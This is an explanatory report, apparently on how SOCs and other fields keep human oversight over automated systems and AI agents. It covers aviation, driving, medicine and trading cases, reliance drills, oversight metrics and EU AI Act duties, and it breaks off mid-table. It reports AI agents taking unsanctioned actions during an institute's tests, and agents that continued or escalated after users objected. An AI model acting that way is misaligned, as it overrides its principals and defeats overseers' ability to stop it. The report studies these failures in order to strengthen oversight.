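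AISI later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. It describes these as runs of a single challenge, while the technical paper that Willison quotes refers to two challenges. The rate of about 8% of runs is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute had disabled some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and had deliberately given the agents internet access without explicitly telling them what they were forbidden to do there.

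The decision to stop was clearly right, and it was also easy. The staff ended the tests and quarantined the systems involved, and later that day they cut off all users' access to the models. Abandoning a test does little harm, because someone can run it again. An analyst deciding whether to disconnect a hospital's server has a harder choice, because the disruption may do harm that can't be undone.

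The one-hour response time covers only the period from discovery to containment. The technical paper dates the activity from 25 to 28 July, so the agents may have been at work for about three days before anyone noticed. The paper also reports that the agents' attempts failed and caused no known harm. Most had presumably failed before the team stepped in, so stopping the tests mainly prevented further attempts.

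This one success gives almost no information about how often human oversight works. With one success in one case, the true success rate could still be as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. The ten runs count as only one success, because the same team responded to the same alarm and stopped everything at once. Incidents in which oversight fails completely are also the least likely to be reported, because an institute can publish a report about runaway agents only if somebody notices them.

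Calculating how often people intervene successfully requires knowing the total number of incidents, including any that went unnoticed. An organisation could stage incidents at random times, without warning the staff on duty, and record how many they stopped before a set amount of damage was done. If staff succeeded in all of 30 independent, realistic drills, the lower limit on their success rate would rise from 5% to about 90%.

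## How well has human takeover worked in other high-stakes fields?

Air defence, aviation, driving, medicine and share trading all rely on people to correct automated systems. Official investigators have examined some of the worst failures second by second. The fields differ in how long a person has to act and what happens if they do nothing.

| Field | If the person does nothing | Time available | Record |
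|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot air defence | It holds fire or fires, depending on its mode | About a minute in one case | Two of 11 engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft |
| Airliner collision warnings | The aircraft stays on course | About 35 seconds in one case | Pilots followed 38 to 55% correctly |
| Fighter-jet ground avoidance | The system pulls the aircraft up | A few seconds | At least 12 pilots saved |
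| Supervised self-driving | The car drives on | 5.6 seconds in one case | A pedestrian died |
| Medication alerts | The prescription waits | No fixed limit | In one large study, doctors overrode about half, and about half of those overrides were appropriate |
| Automated share trading | Trading continues | 89 minutes of warnings in one case | The firm lost over $460 million |

### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

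The US Army's Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work with it as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably destroyed every one. They also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

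A Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile system's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. A fault had apparently disabled the device that identifies the aircraft as friendly, and the Tornado's crew didn't know. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

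The crew broke no rules. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised on generic threats rather than on false alarms. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, covering weapons from around the world and not just those Iraq had. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. A human made the final decision but had almost no information with which to check the computer's classification. An analyst who sees an agent's verdict but can't reach the engineers is in much the same position.

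After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley explains that the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor homed in on the F-18. A SOC could make the same mistake if an analyst reconnected a paused agent just to inspect its queue, and the agent then carried out every isolation waiting there.

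A task force of the US Defense Science Board (2005) noted that the nine missile engagements took place among some 41,000 coalition flights. Two mistakes are a tiny fraction of 41,000 flights, but not of 11 engagements. The task force concluded that a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it called for more operator control. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing had already recommended running the systems manually.

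Manual control has risks too, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for it. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one.

Hawley now considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably. The Army has since added false classifications to its training but has not lengthened it much, and similar errors still occur in tests. Hawley's personal view is well informed, but two shootings can't establish how often supervision fails.

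### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had a working collision-avoidance system (TCAS). When two aircraft come too close, their TCAS units coordinate to direct one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

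*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident investigation bureau (BFU), describes how two aircraft collided after a controller's order conflicted with an instruction from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. Forty-three seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich told the Russian crew to descend. About eight seconds later, TCAS issued an instruction to climb to the Russian crew and an instruction to descend to the Boeing crew, and the Boeing descended. A copilot in the Russian cockpit pointed out the instruction to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the order, and both aircraft kept descending until they collided.

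The BFU believes the Russian crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend. Oversight failed here even though the controller noticed the danger and intervened. The intervention came too late to keep the aircraft a safe distance apart, and it defeated an automatic remedy that would otherwise probably have worked.

The controller was working alone at two desks while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alarm and the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through by phone. The Boeing crew reported their descent 13 seconds before impact, but the Zurich controller was dealing with a third aircraft and didn't hear them. The Russian airline's manual also gave conflicting guidance, describing air traffic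 control as having the highest priority in avoiding collisions but prohibiting manoeuvres against TCAS advice.

That conflict between rules no longer exists. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) states that pilots must follow TCAS immediately, even against a controller's instructions. In practice, compliance varies. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, studied 1,176 advisories from a year of European radar data. Eight seconds after the advisory, pilots were following 37.9% correctly by a strict measure, and 55.0% by one that allowed for reaction time and the aircraft's limits. By the second measure, pilots were responding to another 31.4% in the right direction but too weakly. The radar data were imprecise and couldn't show why pilots departed from the advisories.

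EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* describes a survey of 3,800 pilots, who reported not following 15% of advisories, mainly because they could see the other aircraft. A pilot who does this may be right, but may also be looking at the wrong aircraft. Two decades after Überlingen, a clear rule has evidently not been enough by itself, and Airbus now offers functions that help crews fly the advised manoeuvre through the autopilot.

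### A system that waits until the last moment

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. Flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). Pilots can black out in hard turns or lose their sense of which way is up. Earlier systems only gave warnings, which did little for unconscious pilots and could be misinterpreted by disoriented ones.

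The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't responded, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then returns control. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how it saved a student who had passed out and was less than four seconds from death.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains how the system's designers chose when it should act. Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. This identified the point after which pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance. The time between that point and the last moment when the aircraft could still clear the ground is the "nuisance budget". A pilot who hasn't pulled up by then probably can't, so the pilot's inaction is evidence that the system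 should take over. This reasoning doesn't apply to cyber defence, because an analyst's silence at three in the morning isn't evidence that a server is under attack.

The designers of the ground collision avoidance system for aircraft ranked "do no harm" first among their aims, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing a collision third. Pilots can override the system or switch it off, and *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) lists the pilot's ability to intervene as a basic requirement for a recovery manoeuvre. In interviews with 15 test pilots, Lyons and colleagues found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

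In testing, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. These counts come from the developers and leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Even so, the system has the best record of the six because it does not depend on the pilot to act.

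The design doesn't transfer easily even to other aircraft. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* tested a version for general aviation that prevented 98.5% of crashes in simulation. But on records of more than 8,000 ordinary flights, it would have intervened unnecessarily in over 30%, especially around airports, where aircraft fly close to the ground on purpose.

### The Uber crash and the time drivers need

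On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel, when it killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its reconstruction in 2019.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The sensors detect Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
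| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software keeps changing its classification and fails to predict her path |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alarm and starts to slow |
| 0.02 | The driver takes the steering wheel |

Uber had designed the one-second delay to prevent unnecessary braking and give the driver time to take over, but the car sounded no alarm until the delay was over. Uber had also disabled the car's factory emergency braking while Uber's own software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one. The driver had been looking at a phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its drivers as a contributing factor.

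In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies, most of them in simulators. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a request to take over, but averages for different test conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when holding a device or looking at something other than the road.

These figures give a rough idea of what an earlier alarm could have achieved. At 44 miles an hour, the car was about 110 metres from the point of impact when it first detected Herzberg. If an alarm had sounded then, an average driver would have travelled 53 metres before responding and about 28 more while braking hard, stopping with nearly 30 metres to spare. But a driver who took six seconds to respond would have hit her before touching the brake. And if a car sounded an alarm at every object it couldn't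 yet classify, its driver would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

More recent evidence from ordinary drivers is also discouraging. In 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation into crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes under the driver's supervision. In 59 of the 109 crashes for which it had enough data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. Since the regulator looked only at crashes, these figures leave out drivers who took over in time. In the same year, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month. They learned to respond to the car's attention reminders just quickly enough to stop them escalating, then went back to what they were doing, so a response did not show that a driver was watching the road.

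### When doctors override the computer

Hospital software interrupts doctors when a prescription might be dangerous, for example because the patient has a recorded allergy. The doctor must then change the prescription or override the alert to proceed. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues examined more than 157,000 alerts and found that doctors overrode 52.6% of them.

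Reviewers judged about 53% of a sample of the doctors' overrides appropriate. The share was 92% for allergy alerts, perhaps because many recorded allergies are out of date or trivial, but only 12% for alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function. If the sample is typical, doctors rightly overrode about 28% of all alerts and wrongly overrode about 25%. A hospital that simply tried to reduce overrides would discourage the appropriate ones as well as the mistakes.

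In intensive care, Wong and colleagues (2018) found that 82% of 2,448 overrides of medication alerts were appropriate. Actual or potential harm from the drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones, so the reviewers' judgements seem to reflect a real difference in risk. A SOC could grade its analysts' overrides by type of alert in the same way, though reviewers would often find it harder to establish whether an intruder was present than whether a patient had a kidney problem.

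### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, a technician failed to copy new trading software to one of its eight servers, and a setting in the new software reactivated old, defective code on that server. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later found that from about 8:01 a.m. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

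In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, but this activated the old code on those servers too and made the losses worse. Knight lost more than $460 million and agreed to be acquired within months.

Earlier human attention could have prevented the loss, and so could a simple automatic limit. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account that collected these trades, but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. The account ended the episode with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, growing by an average of roughly $2 million every second, which was too fast for anyone to enforce the limit by hand.

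An SEC rule already required firms like Knight to have automatic controls that block orders above preset financial limits, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for violating it. US exchanges must also halt trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020. These halts give people time to think, which Knight's staff needed.

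### What carries over to cyber defence

Cyber defenders have a large advantage over a Patriot crew because they can often restore a server from backup. This justifies letting an agent isolate a laptop on far weaker evidence than firing a missile would require. Defenders lose this advantage once an intruder has copied confidential data, because restoring a backup does not make the data secret again.

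Auto GCAS works partly because terrain is fixed and engineers know how tightly an F-16 can turn. An attacker may spread in 27 seconds or wait for weeks, so a defensive agent can't calculate the last safe moment to act. Attackers also adapt, so an agent's success rate against last year's attacks predicts its future performance less well than a collision system's test record does.

Drivers' response times don't apply to analysts either, because an analyst has to work out which of several cases needs attention and what has already happened in it, while a driver has only one road to watch. The Zurich controller's situation is closer to an analyst's. The BFU thought that one person could normally have handled three aircraft safely, and the controller thought so too until the telephone failed. SOC cases also tend to arrive together, because one intruder can set off alarms on dozens of machines,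 so an analyst's performance on quiet nights may be a poor guide to their performance during an attack.

Cyber defence faces almost the same danger from conflicting orders. Suppose an agent moves the payroll service from a suspect server to its backup and isolates the first server, while an analyst working from an earlier alert disconnects the backup. Either action might be sensible alone, but together they take payroll offline. Aviation gives TCAS priority over the controller because the units in both aircraft coordinate and have newer information. A SOC shouldn't automatically give the agent priority, since the analyst may know about a migration that the agent doesn't. But it needs to decide in advance whose order prevails, and to show each party what the other has done.

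Knight's unused limit closely resembles an hourly cap on an agent's containment actions, since both can take effect before anyone works out what has gone wrong. But a trading firm that stops trading mostly loses business, while a defender that reaches its cap during a real attack leaves the remaining machines exposed, so a SOC needs someone available with the authority to raise the cap.

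## What makes human intervention more reliable?

An analyst may miss an agent's mistake because they see only the agent's account of its work, read its verdict before thinking about the case, or have gone months without seeing it fail. Each problem has its own proposed remedies, some tested carefully and others hardly at all. Few of the tests took place in a security operations centre (SOC).

### Evidence from outside the agent

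Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant was using it to order a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log recorded three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

The researchers then built a new review screen. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked each to the relevant screenshots, and marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Another 12 people each judged four finished tasks on this screen and four on the old one, and half the agent's answers were wrong. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new screen and 35 of 48 with the old one, a negligible difference. They found errors faster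 with the new screen, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident with the new screen, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

The ticks may help explain the misplaced confidence, because they were based on the agent's own reasoning, which the new design made easier to read but didn't check. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the screen showed a green tick.

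For the server with the renamed files, a better screen would fetch the change ticket directly and use separate software to test whether a sample of the files still opens. This takes engineering work in advance but only seconds per case. The approach has had little direct testing, but the argument for it is strong, because even careful reading would not have revealed the item missing from the pizza log.

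### Reviewing the whole plan

An agent can also ask for approval of a complete plan instead of each step. The analyst then answers fewer questions and can see how the steps affect each other. For example, the analyst could see that blocking one address would cut off the backups needed for a later restore.

However, people can accept a bad plan as readily as a bad answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a deliberate flaw, such as a missing step. One group had to answer questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompt.

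The assumptions group accepted flawed plans significantly less often than the "what if" group, but did not differ significantly from the group with no prompt. Combining the two exercises brought no measurable gain, although participants rated the combination most helpful. In a further analysis that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of an accurate judgement than the group with no prompt. Several other results in that analysis also reverse the main ones, so it may contain a coding error. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence that any of the prompts help.

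An agent can also carry out a good plan badly. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) looks for points during a task where asking for confirmation would let the user step in without adding needless work. A SOC could have an analyst approve the plan once, then require new approval if the agent departs from it or reaches an irreversible step.

### Explanations people can check

*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people decide strategically whether an explanation is worth their effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises the five studies behind this argument, which had 731 participants. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

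Longer explanations don't reliably help. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and online workers on decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning from the AI made people more likely to follow its wrong suggestions, while highlighting within the text had no significant effect. *From Text to Trust* (2025) added a language model's analysis to another AI model's predictions about income and reoffending, and found that this didn't significantly change people's accuracy or how often they followed wrong predictions.

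People can also trust an agent's answer too readily when its steps look sensible. In another of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the steps and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions, though the tasks were not evenly matched.

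On this evidence, a link to three files that no longer open is more promising than three paragraphs on why the renaming resembles ransomware, because the analyst can check the files in seconds. The three paragraphs would probably help the analyst little and might do harm.

### Judging before seeing the answer

If an analyst has to record a judgement before seeing the agent's answer, that answer can't shape the first judgement. Psychologists call this requirement a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. In the best-known test with AI, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and replace it. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

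Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

| Share of people who found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing functions recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait. The forcing functions also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

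Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing functions did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. AHRQ PSNet's *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (2019), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes an older trial without AI. Doctors who used an exercise designed to counter bias diagnosed cases no more accurately than doctors who did not, although those who used it believed it had worked.

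Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 participants initially disagreed with an AI system. The more confident they were in their own answer, the less often they switched to the AI's, even after controlling for which answer was right. An analyst who decides too early that the renaming is a migration may dismiss good evidence of ransomware.

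The extra thinking also lengthens the queue. Suppose six questions arrive each hour and each takes five minutes to review, so that the average wait for an answer is ten minutes. If requiring a first judgement adds two minutes to each review, the average wait rises to about 23 minutes. A SOC might therefore require a first judgement before isolating an important server but not before isolating a laptop.

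### A second reviewer

Two analysts should catch more of an agent's wrong requests than one, but how many more depends on how often they miss the same ones. Suppose each catches 60%. If their misses are unrelated, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the wrong requests get past both. If both read the same misleading summary, and the second catches only 20% of what the first missed, 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% get past both.

Two analysts checking the same work may also each rely on the other to catch mistakes. If this cuts each analyst's detection rate from 60% to 40%, together they would miss 36% of mistakes (0.6 × 0.6) even if their misses were unrelated, only slightly fewer than the 40% that one careful analyst would miss.

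Tests of paired reviewers have had mixed results. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe one study in which using two searchers reduced the tendency to miss rare targets and another in which it did not. They warn that the practice may cost too much. Pairing at least doubles the hours spent on each review, and on a night shift with one analyst it means waking a second.

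The second reviewer is more likely to be worth adding if they decide without seeing the first decision and look at different evidence. For the server, one person could inspect the files while the other phones the engineers. But if either can block the action, the pair will also refuse more correct requests than one person would.

### Planting errors to keep people alert

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers miss a larger share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. When targets are rare, searchers also decide faster that nothing is there and look at fewer objects before deciding.

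Many airports counter this with threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the system inserts stored pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. This makes threats seem more common, gives screeners regular feedback and measures how many threats they find.

Becker and colleagues tested the idea on students searching for a T or an O among similar shapes. In one experiment, they added 50 trials with planted targets to 150 ordinary trials, a third more than students would otherwise have done. After each planted trial, they told students where the target was. The students' detection rate on the ordinary trials rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. Researchers had previously tried delaying people's answers, filming the searchers, and showing them which areas they had not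 yet searched, but none of these reduced the problem with rare targets.

But when every planted target was the same letter, students got no better at finding the other target letter. A SOC that plants only false ransomware alarms therefore shouldn't expect its analysts to get better at noticing when an agent wrongly clears a phishing email. The experiment also differed from SOC work. Targets appeared in one in five ordinary trials, far more often than a good agent makes mistakes, and spotting a letter is much simpler than investigating an alert.

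*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes planting mistakes in AI advice at work, much as companies send staff fake phishing emails. The organisers choose a mistake that is neither obvious nor trivial, assess the risk, run the drill, check for harm and debrief the people involved. They might first warn someone who misses the mistake, then offer training if it happens again. The paper does not test the drills.

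In a SOC, the organisers would have to ensure that approving a planted request changes nothing on the real server. They should also be able to suspend drills immediately during an attack. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills may make staff anxious, or lead them to reject good advice or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. The researchers also consider live drills too dangerous in some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons.

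### Practising the override and the underlying work

Noticing an AI agent's mistake helps only if people can then stop the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures between people and AI agents. In 60, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop the action. In another 42, someone recognised the problem and tried to stop the agent or take over, but did not regain control. In 25 of those, the agent continued or went further after the user had objected.

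A stop control should therefore cut off the agent's access from outside instead of sending it another instruction. The SecODD framework makes an agent's authority depend on rehearsed overrides and rollbacks, which would expose a broken control before an emergency. A useful drill would have the night analyst stop a test agent halfway through isolating several machines, work out what it had already changed, and restore service. This takes hours of staff time, but without it an organisation can only guess how long recovery will take.

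*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that current agent designs weaken the abilities that oversight requires. People who supervise an agent do less of the underlying work, so they lose practice at it and know less about what is happening. They also have to approve actions faster than they can examine them. If developers then train agents on those approvals, they may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even rarer.

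The argument draws on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. The newer evidence is more mixed, and includes developers' accounts of their own waning attention and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows that a SOC analyst who supervises agents for a year becomes worse at investigating intrusions. That decline seems quite likely, but someone should measure it.

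Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the work without AI, move between assisted and unassisted tasks, and take enforced breaks. In a SOC, an analyst might investigate every twentieth alert before the agent does, or spend one week in six on unassisted work. These remedies don't rely on tired reviewers noticing their own tiredness. However, the paper doesn't test them, and one week in six would take about 17% of an analyst's time away from answering the agent's questions.

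### Oversight as a job

Even well-rested people may misunderstand their job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops with 12 people who had experience grading students' work. They had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each.

Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They realised they couldn't finish, and felt frustrated, bored or useless. On reflection, they preferred to focus on unusual answers, extreme marks, and cases where an AI error could make a student fail. One participant who set out to prevent unfair failures had a better experience than the others in the same group.

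The participants then designed their own review screens. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers, because a button beside every answer encourages people to mark them all. The groups' designs also included filters, confidence scores, reminders to take breaks, and a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers with colleagues. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on job satisfaction to produce twelve design considerations, including variety, a clear role, feedback, contact with colleagues and a manageable workload.

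The workshops show how a small group approached an unfamiliar task. They don't show whether the new screens would help people catch more errors. Still, the advice to define the job clearly is easy to follow. A SOC could tell its night analyst to look for wrongly isolated servers and missing change tickets, and leave routine laptop isolations to a random check the next day. It would have to accept that nobody looks at most of those isolations when they happen.

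### Measuring an organisation's own oversight

Few of these remedies have been tested in SOCs, so an organisation has to find out which ones work for its own analysts. It can't learn this from approval rates. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that people who accept everything an accurate system suggests can perform well without being able to tell its good advice from its bad.

Suppose analysts approve 97% of an agent's requests. Each row below produces that same figure.

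| Requests that are wrong | Wrong requests the analysts refuse | Correct requests the analysts refuse | Wrong requests approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | All | None | 0 |
| 20% | 15% | None | 170 |
| None | – | 3% | 0 |

The first row describes an imperfect agent with perfect reviewers, the second a bad agent with careless reviewers, and the third a perfect agent with slightly overcautious reviewers. The organisation needs to know which requests were right to tell these cases apart. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) therefore counts four outcomes separately: following correct advice, overriding wrong advice, following wrong advice and overriding correct advice.

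Five measures would cover most of what a SOC needs to know.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | Planted errors refused, divided by all planted errors | Planting only obvious errors |
| Correct requests refused | Refusals among requests known to be correct, divided by all such requests | Treating every refusal as a success |
| Time to a correct override | Time from the agent's wrong action until the correction takes effect | Leaving out cases where nobody intervened |
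| Unanswered escalations | Questions with no decision by the deadline, divided by all questions | Counting an acknowledgement as a decision |
| Successful rollbacks | Rehearsals that restored service in time, divided by all rehearsals | Stopping the clock before users can work again |

Suppose a SOC plants 20 errors over several months and its analysts catch 18, or 90%. Twenty cases leave a lot of room for luck. A standard method, the Wilson interval, calculates the range of plausible detection rates as:

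*(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*

Here p is the share caught (0.9), n is the number planted (20), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is roughly 70% to 97%, so the analysts might be missing almost one error in three, or only one in thirty. If they caught 180 of 200, the range would narrow to about 85% to 93%. Results for individual analysts are even less certain. An analyst who catches five out of five could have a true rate as low as about 57%, so that score is a poor basis for a performance review.

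The detection rate also has to be read together with the share of correct requests refused. Suppose that after training, analysts catch 90% of planted errors instead of 70%, but refuse 20% of correct requests instead of 5%. They may simply have become more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies to AI models that check other AI models' work, separates this from real improvement with a measure of sensitivity:

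*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

Here d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of errors caught, F is the share of correct requests refused, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Before the training, d′ is 0.52 − (−1.64), or about 2.2. Afterwards it is 1.28 − (−0.84), or about 2.1, so the analysts are no better at telling wrong requests from correct ones. If one request in 200 is wrong, they now catch one more error in every 1,000 requests and refuse about 149 more correct ones.

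This could still be a good trade if each error would take a hospital offline, but it would be a bad one if errors affected only laptops. A SOC that wanted better judgement rather than more caution would need a different remedy.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for two further signs: reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Both are easy to collect but ambiguous, since an experienced analyst may also work faster and need to ask less. The researchers warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may try to improve the measure instead of the oversight. For example, an analyst whose pay depends on catching planted errors has a good reason to refuse anything that looks like a test.

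## What do laws and official guidance require, and who is accountable?

Very few laws yet specify when a security operations centre (SOC) must have a person approve an AI agent's action. The European Union's AI Act has binding rules on human oversight, but they take effect in December 2027 at the earliest and probably exclude most cyber-defence tools. Government cyber security agencies give more specific advice, which organisations can usually ignore without breaking the law.

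Most of that advice dates from 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's (ASD's) ACSC and its five partner agencies published guidance on AI agents on 1 May. ASD's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* also appeared in 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine dates the NCSC's interim advice to 20 August. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the industrial control systems that run equipment such as pumps and power stations.

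| Rule or advice | Binding? | Whom it addresses | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 (staff training) | Yes | Anyone who supplies an AI system or uses one at work | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (design for oversight) | Yes | Companies that supply high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 (duties in use) | Yes | Organisations that use high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
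| Six-agency guidance on AI agents | No | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Now |
| Australian guidance on AI in cyber defence | No | Senior security leaders | Now |
| NCSC interim advice | No | Organisations that run highly autonomous agents | Until formal guidance replaces it |
| Principles for industrial control systems | No | Owners and operators of those systems | Now |

### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

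The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Most of these duties apply to "high-risk" systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. *Article 14*, as published online by the European Commission, lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The examples apply them to the server with the renamed files.

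| What the overseer must be able to do | Example at the server |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions | The analyst knows that the agent can't see a migration that nobody recorded |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The analyst knows that people accept an agent's verdicts too readily |
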